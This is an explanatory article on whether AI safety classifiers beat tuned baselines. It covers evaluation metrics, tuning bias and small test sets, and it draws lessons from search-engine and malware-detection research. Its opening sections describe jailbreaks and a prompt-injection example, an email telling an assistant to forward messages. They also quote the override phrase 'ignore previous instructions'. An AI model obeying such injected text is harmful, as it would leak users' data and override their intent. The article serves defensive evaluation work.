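# Do AI safety classifiers beat tuned simple baselines?

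## Safety classifiers, simple baselines and how they are compared

An AI safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a tool output (text that a program such as a search engine or mail client returns to a language model) for harm, signs of an attack, or quality. Companies use the score to block the text, send it for a closer check, or train another model. They add these classifiers to chatbots and AI agents because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them.

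Researchers often publish new safety classifiers, usually as improvements, but the size of an improvement depends on the method the classifier is compared with. A simple baseline is a well-understood method, used for comparison, that takes little compute or effort. It is a tuned baseline if researchers choose its settings, features and threshold on validation data (examples held back from training for this purpose) with about as much effort as they spent on the new method. Much of the reported progress in safety classifiers may be real, but some may come from comparing a carefully tuned method with a poorly tuned one.

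### Three families of classifier

Prompt-attack detectors look for two kinds of hostile text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction placed in text that the model reads while doing another task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The detector reads the email and returns a score of, say, 0.97. An application with a threshold of 0.5 would then withhold the email from the assistant.

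Harmful-content classifiers classify text by its subject matter, whether or not anyone is trying to trick the model. Given a response that explains how to build a pipe bomb, one might return "unsafe" and the category "weapons". Many recent ones are guard models, separate language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes two well-known examples. Llama Guard identifies unsafe text and its category of harm, while WildGuard reports whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the model refused. When a classifier blocks an exchange, the system typically shows the user a stock refusal.

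Reward models score the quality of responses, and developers use the scores to train another model or choose among its outputs. They learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. For example, a reward model might give two answers to a question about boiling eggs scores of 1.8 and 0.4. Under the usual formula, the difference of 1.4 means a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.4), about 80%, that people prefer the first answer. The standard test counts how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score, and guessing gets half the pairs right. Reward models belong with the other two families because the preferences often cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

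### The cheap rivals

A keyword filter flags any text that matches an entry in a list of words or patterns. It takes almost no compute to run and anyone can see why it flagged something, but Wang and colleagues note that it works less well against attacks that depart from known patterns. It can also flag harmless text, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Tuning it means adding and removing entries while tracking both missed attacks and false alarms.

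Naive Bayes replaces the handmade list with counts. It records how often each word occurs in known attacks and in known harmless texts, then adds up the evidence from every word in a new text:

log-odds of attack = log[P(attack) / P(harmless)] + sum over words of log[P(word | attack) / P(word | harmless)]

If "ignore" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in attacks and 1 of every 10,000 in harmless prompts, each occurrence multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent. It counts "ignore previous instructions" as three separate clues even though those words often appear together, so its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, but it can still rank texts well.

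A TF-IDF classifier starts from similar counts and gives less weight to common words. It multiplies a word's count in a text by the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, and a word that occurs in one text out of a hundred gets log 100, about 4.6. Logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each word or phrase and converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. It fits all the coefficients together, so words that always appear side by side split the weight between them. Several settings can be tuned, including the length of the phrases, the penalty on large coefficients and the weighting scheme.

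A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model, often a small one. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p(token | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity filter gives low scores to ordinary prose and high scores to the strings of gibberish that some automated attacks append to a harmful request. A windowed version scores short stretches of text separately, so that fluent writing around the gibberish does not bring down the average. The filter has little ability to detect fluent jailbreaks, because they also score low.

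The simplest baseline is a length rule, which might flag any prompt over a certain number of characters, since many jailbreaks put a short request inside pages of set-up. For reward models, the length baseline predicts that the longer of two responses is preferred.

It is harder to say whether a linear probe counts as a simple baseline. The probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed. In *Beyond AUROC*, a study of jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on only 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts and used cross-validation to choose the layer. Fitting such a probe takes little computation, but producing the activations requires running a model with seven or eight billion parameters. A company that was going to run the model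 anyway can add a probe at almost no extra cost. A company that wants to screen text before it reaches any large model would have to run one just for the probe, and a company that rents a model through an interface that hides the activations cannot use a probe.

The same probe can therefore be the new method in one paper and the baseline in another. Tehabsim and colleagues include it among the detectors they examine and use windowed perplexity as their surface-level baseline. A paper introducing a fine-tuned guard model could reasonably use the probe as a baseline.

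### From a score to an alert

The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for papers because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how many attacks the test set contains. A deployed detector does need a threshold, and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate measures performance at one. It is the share of harmful items that score above a threshold chosen so that a stated share of harmless items, perhaps 1%, also scores above it.

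A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that tracks how a prompt's internal representation sits among those of known harmless and malicious examples from layer to layer. With the chat model Llama-2 and one family of suffix attacks, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate. Nearly all the attacks scored in a narrow band just under the threshold, so letting the measured false-alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection to 100%. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the detectors that use a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over twelve attack families, although their average AUROC reached 0.962.

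The choice of measure can reverse a baseline's ranking. Averaged over the same twelve families on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.935 and the perplexity filter had 0.574, not much better than chance. But at the 1% target, the perplexity filter caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. The filter caught all of the suffix attacks just mentioned, and MTK caught none. On the other three chat models, MTK caught more attacks than the filter at the 1% target, though on Llama-3 the difference was small (17.4% to 16.0%).

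Neither measure gives the share of alerts that are correct, known as precision, because precision depends on how common attacks are. Take a service that receives one million prompts, of which 0.1% are attacks, and a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which makes 9,990 false alerts. Of the 10,890 alerts in total, about 8% are right. If π is the share of attacks, the general formula is

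precision = π × detection rate / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same numbers for defences against deception and shows that cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 47%. Precision of 8% is easier to tolerate when an alert triggers a second automated check than when it blocks a paying customer.

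Test sets rarely resemble that service's traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors, a logistic regression on which tools an agent called and how it behaved, had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar drop in precision for a fine-tuned prompt-injection detector, from 89.3% to 7.0%, as the ratio of harmless to hostile inputs rose from 90:10 to 999:1.

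Precision also depends on the kind of harmless text used in the test. At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues built had a precision of 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% against the benchmark's deliberately difficult ones. This makes precision figures from different papers hard to compare. Detection rates at a stated false-alarm rate are somewhat easier to compare, as long as the harmless texts are similar.

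### What tuning does to a score

Nearly every method has settings, and the choice of settings affects its score. Suppose a method's validation scores across its possible settings roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02. One try gives 0.90 on average. The best of n tries gives, on average, 0.90 plus 0.02 times the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

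| Settings tried | Expected best validation score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 50 | 0.945 |
| 200 | 0.955 |

Suppose two teams test the same method under different names. If one team tries 50 settings and the other runs the method once with its default settings, the first reports 0.945 on average and the second 0.900, a gap of 4.5 points.

Some of that gap is luck. A setting can score highest because it is better or because it happened to suit the particular validation examples, and picking the maximum favours both. If half the variance between settings is luck, the winning setting should score about 0.9225 on fresh data, 2.25 points below its validation score. An unbiased estimate therefore needs test data that played no part in the choice. The other 2.25 points are a real improvement that the second team would also have found with the same search, so fresh test data does not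 make a comparison with an untuned baseline fair.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to test what happens when researchers choose settings on the test data, against textbook advice. Scores rose on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 main pairings of model and benchmark the rise was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every method was tuned on the test set, but tuning only one side of a comparison this way favored that side.

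Zhang and Zhao (2026) re-examined one of their own results in *Winning by Peeking*. Their system for automatically choosing machine-learning models had won on 59.4% of a group of datasets. Its win rate fell to 34.3% once they stopped it from selecting on the test set and gave all systems equal computing resources. The selection rule accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computing for most of the rest. They measured the selection bias directly at no more than 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard bound predicts. All the candidates were tested on the same examples, so most of the luck in their scores was shared and cancelled out.

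Tuning can also make performance worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs and found that in about 10% of cases the selected setting did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The same risk applies to classifiers made of a language model and instructions, where the setting being tuned is the wording of the prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, showed that the winning prompt's score can be too high when the same questions are used to choose and score it, and that correcting for this can change whether the tuned prompt appears to beat the default.

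In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed that language researchers report the expected best validation score for every number of tries up to the number they ran. This requires no extra experiments. The probability that the best of n tries scores at or below v is the share of observed scores at or below v, raised to the power n, and the expected maximum follows from these probabilities. They applied the method to a word-count logistic regression and a small neural network on a sentiment task. With fewer than ten tries, the logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. After 50 tries each, the neural network's best result was 40.5% and the logistic regression's was 39.8%, so a paper could have honestly reported either model as the winner, depending on the number of tries. A training run took 39 seconds on a graphics processor for the network and 1.56 seconds on an ordinary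 processor for the logistic regression, so equal training time would have allowed about 25 tries of the logistic regression for each try of the network.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning lay behind a published comparison of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the published scores took about 2 tries for the word-overlap baseline and about 20 for the newly proposed model, and all four models substantially beat their published scores when given a larger budget. Dodge and colleagues conclude that a method that wins with the smaller tuning budget would still win with its rival's budget, but a win with the larger budget may be due to the method, the budget or both. Readers can seldom tell which case applies. Of fifty papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings and 10% reported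 the number of tries.

How much effort counts as comparable is partly a matter of judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving each method a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean identical settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) suggests 25 to 50 tries as a practical compromise, having found that settings caused more variation than random seeds in 92% of cases. Both works concern reinforcement learning, so the numbers may not carry over to text classifiers. Giving each method the same number of tries can also be unfair, because people have used some methods for decades and already know which settings are worth trying. A TF-IDF classifier probably benefits from this, and may need fewer tries than a new architecture to get close to its best performance.

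### What a small test set cannot show

On a test with 40 harmless prompts, each false alarm adds 2.5 percentage points to the measured false-alarm rate, so the result can be 0% or 2.5% but not 1%. A detector with a true rate of 1% has a 67% chance of raising no false alarms on such a test, and one with a true rate of 5% still has a 13% chance. Zero false alarms is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 7%. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a 7% rate would produce about 70,000 false alerts, compared with 9,990 at 1%.

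If a classifier raises no false alarms on n harmless items, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n, so supporting a claim of "at most 1%" takes about 300 harmless items with no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues' TF-IDF classifier flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. They reported a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% and, at a 2% attack rate, a precision of at least 77%, rather than the 0% and 100% that the raw counts would have given. Even with 1,000 harmless prompts, ten false alarms leave a range of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the false-alarm rate.

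The threshold is also a setting that has to be chosen, and small samples make it unstable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, uses one test set with 585 harmless tool outputs, so a threshold set for 1% false alarms depends on about six of them. The study sets that threshold on the same harmless outputs it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors because a real deployment would have to set the threshold in advance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold set for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts can, by chance alone, produce about 9% on new prompts of the same kind.

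Thresholds transfer even less well to a different kind of prompt. An MTK threshold set on tidy, curated instructions flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. In the suffix-attack example, a difference of two percentage points in the false-alarm rate separated 11% detection from 100%, so a large difference between a new detector and its baseline can come entirely from where each threshold happened to fall.

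### Four things "a gain" can mean

If a new injection detector catches 85% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, its gain over no defence is 85 percentage points. That figure is useful to a company with no defence in place, but it gives no reason to prefer this detector to any other.

Suppose next that a keyword list somebody wrote in an afternoon catches 40% at the same false-alarm rate. The classifier's gain over this untuned baseline is 45 points, but another week of work on the list could have closed part of that gap. Comparisons like this can mislead a whole field for years. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues (2009) found that a decade of claimed improvements in document search had produced no overall gain. Security researchers have also catalogued evaluation pitfalls in their own field.

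A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same examples as the new detector, and tuned with equal care, might catch 80%, 5 points less than the detector. This is the comparison that tests whether the new architecture itself adds something. With a few hundred test items, a 5-point difference may be due to chance.

The hardest claim to support is that a classifier beats a tuned baseline with equal overhead on new data, with both attacks and harmless text drawn from sources that neither method was trained on. Wang and colleagues measure overhead as the extra delay and graphics memory that a defence adds to the system it protects. Equal overhead matters because the time and memory saved by a lighter filter can be used for something else, such as a slower check on the 5% of prompts it scores as most suspicious.

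Methods can compare differently on new data than on familiar data. The TF-IDF classifier might reach 80% by relying on a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in one dataset but isn't the property of interest, such as a phrase that the dataset's makers put into every attack. On attacks from other sources, it could drop to 20% while the new detector stayed at 60%, in which case the 5-point gain on the original data would understate the detector's advantage. The detector could equally have learned the same shortcut, even though it costs a hundred times as much to run.

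## What surveys and re-runs found in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued about weak baselines since at least 2009. They have surveyed old papers and re-run experiments, two approaches that answer different questions. A search engine's task is close to a safety classifier's. It scores each document for relevance to a query, and the usual simple baseline adds up weighted word counts, much as a TF-IDF classifier does.

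### How researchers test a search engine

In ad hoc retrieval, a system receives a new query and ranks a fixed collection of documents by relevance. Many of the standard test collections come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs every year. Each collection includes documents, topics (statements of what a user wants to know) and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Nobody can judge half a million documents for every topic, so assessors judge a pool of the top results from the participating systems, as Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) explain in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, a survey of neural search methods. Scoring programs count every unjudged document as irrelevant, which can penalise a later method that finds relevant documents the older systems missed.

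Researchers reuse these collections for years. Robust04, from TREC's 2004 Robust track, has about 528,000 documents, mostly news articles, and 249 topics with some 311,000 judgements. The original teams submitted their results, known as runs, before any judgements existed, and TREC typically allows each team only three runs. Later users can try as many variants as they like.

The usual measure is average precision. Each relevant document a system retrieves is scored by the share of relevant documents among those ranked at or above it, and each one it misses scores zero. Average precision is the mean of these scores over all relevant documents in the collection. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks one first and another fourth but doesn't retrieve the other, its average precision is (1 + 2/4 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Mean average precision, shortened here to AP, is the average over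 all topics.

The standard simple baseline is BM25, a formula from the 1990s:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k1 + 1) / [f + k1 × (1 − b + b × length / average length)]

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The setting k1 controls how quickly the effect of repeated occurrences levels off, and b controls how much the formula penalises long documents. With k1 at 1.2 and a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count for a little under twice as much as one.

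BM25 cannot find a document that uses none of the query's words. RM3, a method from 2004, reduces this problem with query expansion. It runs a first search, treats the top results as relevant, adds prominent words from them to the query and searches again. For example, it might add "coronary" to a search for "heart attack". Its three main settings are how many documents to use, how many words to take from them, and how much weight the original query keeps.

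### A decade of gains that did not add up

Armstrong and colleagues' survey found no overall gain in a decade of document search. They went through every paper from the SIGIR conference between 1998 and 2008 and from CIKM between 2004 and 2008, and found 108 that reported scores for ad hoc retrieval on collections from TREC's Ad-Hoc, Robust, Web and Terabyte tracks. They recorded the baseline score and the improved score from each of the 108 papers.

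Most of the scores fell within the upper half of the original TREC runs and showed no upward trend. Even in 2008, many new results on old collections were below the median of a decade earlier. These results came from the new methods, and the baselines were generally lower still. Only three of the 108 papers reported a score above the best original run made without human help. Terrier, a free search engine, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection with BM25 and query expansion, better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

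Armstrong and colleagues accept that comparing later papers with the best of many original runs may seem harsh, because the winner of a large contest is partly lucky, but they point out that the later researchers had years of hindsight. The stagnation was also easy to miss because most researchers report results only from their own experiments, as Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) note in *Improvements that don't add up*, a conference paper on the same survey. The 108 papers used 83 versions of 11 base collections, so many of their scores were not comparable anyway.

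The comparison with the best runs needs correcting because the top original runs commonly used the long form of TREC topics, which gives a system more information than the short form. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) redrew the main graphs using only results from short topics. Published methods beat the best original short-topic run more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published methods did. Many baselines were still weak, but "no improvement in a decade" is probably too strong for short queries.

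Dozens of statistically significant gains can add up to little if the techniques overlap and each is tested against a weak baseline. Suppose a basic system scores 0.20. One paper adds query expansion and reaches 0.23, and another adds a thesaurus and also reaches 0.23. If both techniques help mainly by finding documents that use synonyms, a system with both might score only 0.235. Ten more papers could start from 0.20 and report similar gains without anyone building a system that scores 0.25. A significance test compares a method with the baseline chosen for the paper, so it doesn't show whether the method would improve a better system.

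### Whether a gain survives on a strong system

A technique's gain is additive if it survives when researchers add the technique to a system that already has other improvements. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in one search engine by switching on and off standard techniques, including query expansion, phrase matching and stemming (which treats "search" and "searching" as the same word). The gains added up on average but not in every case.

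Kharazmi and colleagues repeated the test with newer techniques and 101 baseline runs, and the results were much worse. For 71 of the runs they used diversification, which reorders the top results to cover several meanings of a query, such as the car and the animal for "jaguar". They divided the runs into weak, medium and strong by score, and counted how many each technique significantly improved or harmed. Four of the nine versions they tested show the range:

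| Technique | Weak runs improved (of 19) | Medium runs improved (of 42) | Strong runs improved (of 10) | Strong runs harmed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASelect, TREC's subtopics | 18 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| xQuAD, TREC's subtopics | 18 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| FLA, no subtopics | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| xQuADRel, web-directory subtopics | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The first two rows overstate how well the techniques would work in practice, because the lists of meanings came from TREC's own relevance judgements, which a real search engine would not have. Even with these lists, IASelect improved only three of the ten strong runs, though it improved nearly all the weak ones. The strong runs still had room to improve. Rankings that used the right answers to order the top 100 documents as well as possible scored 24% higher on average than the diversified ones, and this was true of strong runs as well as weak ones. The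 other 30 baselines, from a study of Twitter search, showed much the same pattern.

Kharazmi and colleagues also asked whether a researcher without access to a strong system could test a technique on many weak ones instead. Doing so helped only when the technique improved at least three-quarters of the weak baselines, and even then it gave only some confidence that the technique would not harm a strong one. They also looked at the baselines in seven SIGIR papers on diversification from 2010 to 2012 and found none in the strong group. About 44% were in the weak group and the rest were in the medium group.

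Some of the failures on strong runs may have come from poor settings rather than from the techniques themselves. Akcay and colleagues found in 2017 that diversification gains did add up after better tuning.

### Two neural papers and a tuned baseline

By 2018, neural networks had become the fashionable way to rank documents. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018), an opinion piece by a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, asked whether they were any better than older methods when training data was limited. Lin ran two older methods, BM25 and RM3, on Robust04 with the same split of topics into training and test sets as two recent papers, which he did not name.

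To tune the baselines, he tried 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. He measured performance on topics he had not used to choose the settings, which avoided the selection bias described in the previous section. He also tried tuning all the settings together, which did slightly better on the first paper's split of the topics and slightly worse on the second's, where he suspected overfitting.

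The first paper's best neural model had an AP of 0.2971, compared with 0.2865 for that paper's own query-expansion baseline. Lin's version of RM3 on top of BM25 scored 0.2973, which wiped out the gain, although the neural model kept a small lead in the share of relevant documents among the top 20. The second paper had compared its models only with two versions of BM25:

| Method on Robust04 | AP |
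|---|---|
| BM25, as the paper reported it | 0.238 |
| BM25 with extra features, as the paper reported it | 0.250 |
| Best neural model in the paper | 0.272 |
| BM25, Lin's version | 0.253 |
| BM25 with RM3, Lin's version | 0.299 |

The neural model beat the paper's plain BM25 by 0.034. Lin's plain BM25 run scores 0.015 higher than the paper's, which closes a little under half of that gap, and his RM3 run beats the neural model by 0.027. Lin concedes that the second paper focused on another collection and set out to improve existing neural models, which it did. He makes no claim about how common the problem was.

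Tuning is only one possible reason for the better baseline scores. Programs described as implementing BM25 also differ in how they split text into words and which common words they remove. Lin and colleagues give an example from another collection, where one implementation scores 0.186 and another 0.165. Lin still thinks that tuning effort makes the biggest difference. Tuning a baseline well shrinks the gain a paper can report, so researchers have little reason to do it, even if they are acting in good faith.

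A good reply to Lin's comparison is that most neural rankers reorder a list that BM25 has already produced, so they might improve a better list just as much. Lin cited the work on additivity as a reason not to assume this, but he did not test it.

### A survey of 109 papers and a test of five rankers

In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, first checked how common weak baselines were, then ran their own test. They searched eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for papers with results on Robust04, added some from other sources, and found 109 that reported average precision (AP). The median TREC run with short queries had scored 0.258 and the best 0.333. The baseline was below that median in 36 of the papers (33%), and the best new result was below it in 25 (23%). In 65 papers (60%), the best result was below that of an untuned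 RM3 run. Only six papers beat the top run from 2004, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009.

The 18 neural papers were no better. Eight had a baseline below the median, and untuned RM3 beat the best result reported in twelve of them. Some of the 109 papers had other goals, such as speed, so a low score matters less for them.

A survey like this can show that a field's baselines were weak, but not whether any particular gain was real. A method that raises AP from 0.24 to 0.27 might also raise it from 0.30 to 0.33, or it might duplicate the effect of query expansion and add nothing to a system that already uses it. Finding out requires rerunning the method on a strong baseline.

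Yang and colleagues did this with five neural rankers from MatchZoo, a public software toolkit. Each one reordered the results of a tuned BM25 and RM3 system, using a weighted average of the two scores:

score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × RM3 score

They chose α and the other settings on validation topics. At α = 0, the neural model has no influence. They divided the topics into two parts to match Lin's first paper and into five to match his second, and tested on each part in turn.

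| System | AP, two parts | AP, five parts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | 0.2987 | 0.3033 |
| with DSSM | 0.2993 | 0.3026 |
| with CDSSM | 0.2988 | 0.2995 |
| with DRMM | 0.3126 | 0.3152 |
| with KNRM | 0.3033 | 0.3036 |
| with DUET | 0.3021 | 0.3051 |

Only DRMM made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0032), and it remained significant after a correction for testing several models. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported a gain of 0.024 over plain BM25, from 0.255 to 0.279. Over the tuned baseline, the gain was 0.012 with the topics divided into five parts and 0.014 with two. The comparison is rough because the software and the division of topics differed from the original, but it suggests that about half of the reported gain was real. The original DRMM result was also lower than the tuned baseline without a neural model.

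The other four models may have had too little training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that TREC judgements alone may not be enough to train a model to match meanings, which is mainly what DSSM, CDSSM and KNRM try to do. DRMM relies largely on word matches and word frequencies, much like BM25, and DUET does some of both. Yang and colleagues also tested only the MatchZoo versions of these models, which may differ from the originals. However, Lin and colleagues report that Yates and colleagues later reached the same overall result with more models and completely different code, so faulty software is probably not the explanation.

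### Pretraining and the recantation

Nogueira and Cho applied BERT to search in January 2019, the month in which Yang and colleagues carried out most of their survey. BERT is a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and other researchers could adapt it to a new task with far less data. Nogueira and Cho tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real queries from the Bing search engine. Each query scores 1 point if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, down to tenth place. On the test queries, Microsoft's BM25 baseline averaged 0.165, the best earlier neural system 0.281 and BERT 0.359.

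Microsoft used a weak baseline, the 0.165 version of BM25 mentioned above. Replacing it with the 0.186 version cuts BERT's gain by only about 11%, from 0.194 to 0.173, whereas a better baseline erased the gains in Lin's two papers.

MS MARCO has about 500,000 training queries, whereas Lin's doubts were about collections with far fewer. Results on Robust04 soon addressed those doubts too. CEDR, a ranker built on BERT, scored 0.538 on nDCG@20, a measure that gives the most credit for highly relevant documents near the top of the first 20 results. In the re-run by Yang and colleagues, the tuned baseline had scored 0.451 and DRMM had raised that to 0.472. CEDR's score comes from a separate study with its own set-up, but its lead over the baseline is about four times as large as DRMM's.

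Lin took back his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, published in the same journal in December 2019, and called his earlier views "heretical beliefs". By then, other teams had shown that pretrained models could work well without large numbers of relevance judgements. This fits the explanation that the earlier models had lacked data, since BERT had already learned a good deal about word meanings from ordinary text. The weak baselines were a good reason to doubt the gains in the earlier papers, but they could not be used to predict whether the next method would work.

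### BM25 on unfamiliar collections

BM25 has compared better with neural systems on collections they were not trained on. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues built a benchmark called BEIR in 2021 to test this, with 18 datasets from different subjects and tasks. They found BM25 to be a robust baseline. Models that reordered BM25's results did better on average but needed a lot of computation. Dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and look for the closest matches, often did worse than BM25, even though they had beaten it on the kind of data they were trained on.

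Dense retrievers have improved since then. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as increasingly replacing BERT-style models in these systems, with substantial gains in performance. The 2021 BEIR results therefore probably understate how well the best current dense retrievers handle new material.

TREC's yearly contests provide another check, because teams submit their results before anyone has judged the new queries. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that neural rankers with large-scale pretraining again beat traditional methods. Some of the top runs used no dense retrieval, and systems relying on a single dense search were less competitive than in 2021. The track tests new queries rather than new subject areas, so it is an easier test than BEIR.

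Old collections are now less useful for measuring progress, because a large language model may have been trained on them. Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury (2026), in *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks*, analysed 143 publications with results on Robust04 or a TREC collection from 2020. Systems with language-model components have scored about 20% higher on Robust04 since 2023, and 8.8% higher on the newer collection than the best original run. But there were signs that the models' training data included parts of both collections. Scores fell when Staudinger and colleagues left out the affected topics, and too few topics remained to tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from memorisation. Answering that question would require documents and queries that could not have been in the model's training data. Tuning the baseline more carefully would not answer it, because a model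 that had memorised the answers would beat even the best-tuned BM25, which has no training data.

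## What surveys and re-runs found in malware and intrusion detection

For decades, security researchers have trained classifiers to detect malware and hostile network traffic, and their papers have many of the same weaknesses as the search papers. Their task resembles a safety classifier's more than search does, because attacks are much rarer than harmless activity and attackers change their methods to escape detection.

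### Thirty papers and ten pitfalls

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, rated 30 papers for ten common mistakes. They skimmed a decade of papers from the four leading security conferences and chose ones that relied heavily on machine learning, including six on malware and four on network intrusion. Two reviewers rated each paper separately and then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disagreements. When in doubt, the reviewers decided in the paper's favour. Their separate ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement).

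A shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not resemble what the detector would meet in use | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
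| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the detector in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores hide something important, such as false alarms | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper compares its method with too few others, or none | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the classifier itself | 17% |
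| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings or thresholds depend on the test data | 10% |
| Base rate fallacy | The conclusions ignore how rare attacks are | 10% |

Counting partial cases, every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and 90% had some sampling bias. Authors from 13 of the papers answered a follow-up survey, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall.

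The 20% for baselines is six of 30 papers. It isn't directly comparable with the figure from search, where a third of the Robust04 papers had a baseline below the median of the original runs. Arp and colleagues' reviewers judged only whether a paper included suitable comparisons. They did not re-run the baselines or check how well they were tuned, so a paper with a badly tuned word-count classifier could have passed. If badly tuned baselines are counted as weak, the share of papers with weak baselines is probably higher than 20%. The sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, six out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 8% to 39%.

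### What two neural detectors had learned

Arp and colleagues then ran their own experiments, two of which compare a published neural network with a much simpler method. The first network, VulDeePecker, predicts whether a short piece of C code contains a security flaw. The test used 39,757 snippets, about a quarter of them labelled as having a flaw in how they handle buffers (blocks of memory of a fixed size). The simple baseline was a linear support vector machine, or SVM, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does. Its features were runs of three consecutive tokens. Arp and colleagues also tried AutoSklearn, a free tool that automatically searches standard models and combines several of them.

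The second network, Kitsune, looks for intrusions in network traffic. It extracts 115 features from every packet and passes them through 12 small neural networks, whose outputs feed into another. The rival was a boxplot rule, a textbook way of finding outliers. It counts the packets in a sliding ten-second window and raises an alert if the count falls outside these limits:

lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

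upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the counts that a quarter and three-quarters of the windows in clean traffic fall below.

| Detector | Task | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | Code flaws | 0.984 | 81.8% | 2.9% |
| AutoSklearn | Code flaws | 0.982 | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear SVM | Code flaws | 0.986 | 96.3% | 2.9% |
| Kitsune | Intrusions | 0.968 | 88.2% | 0.1% |
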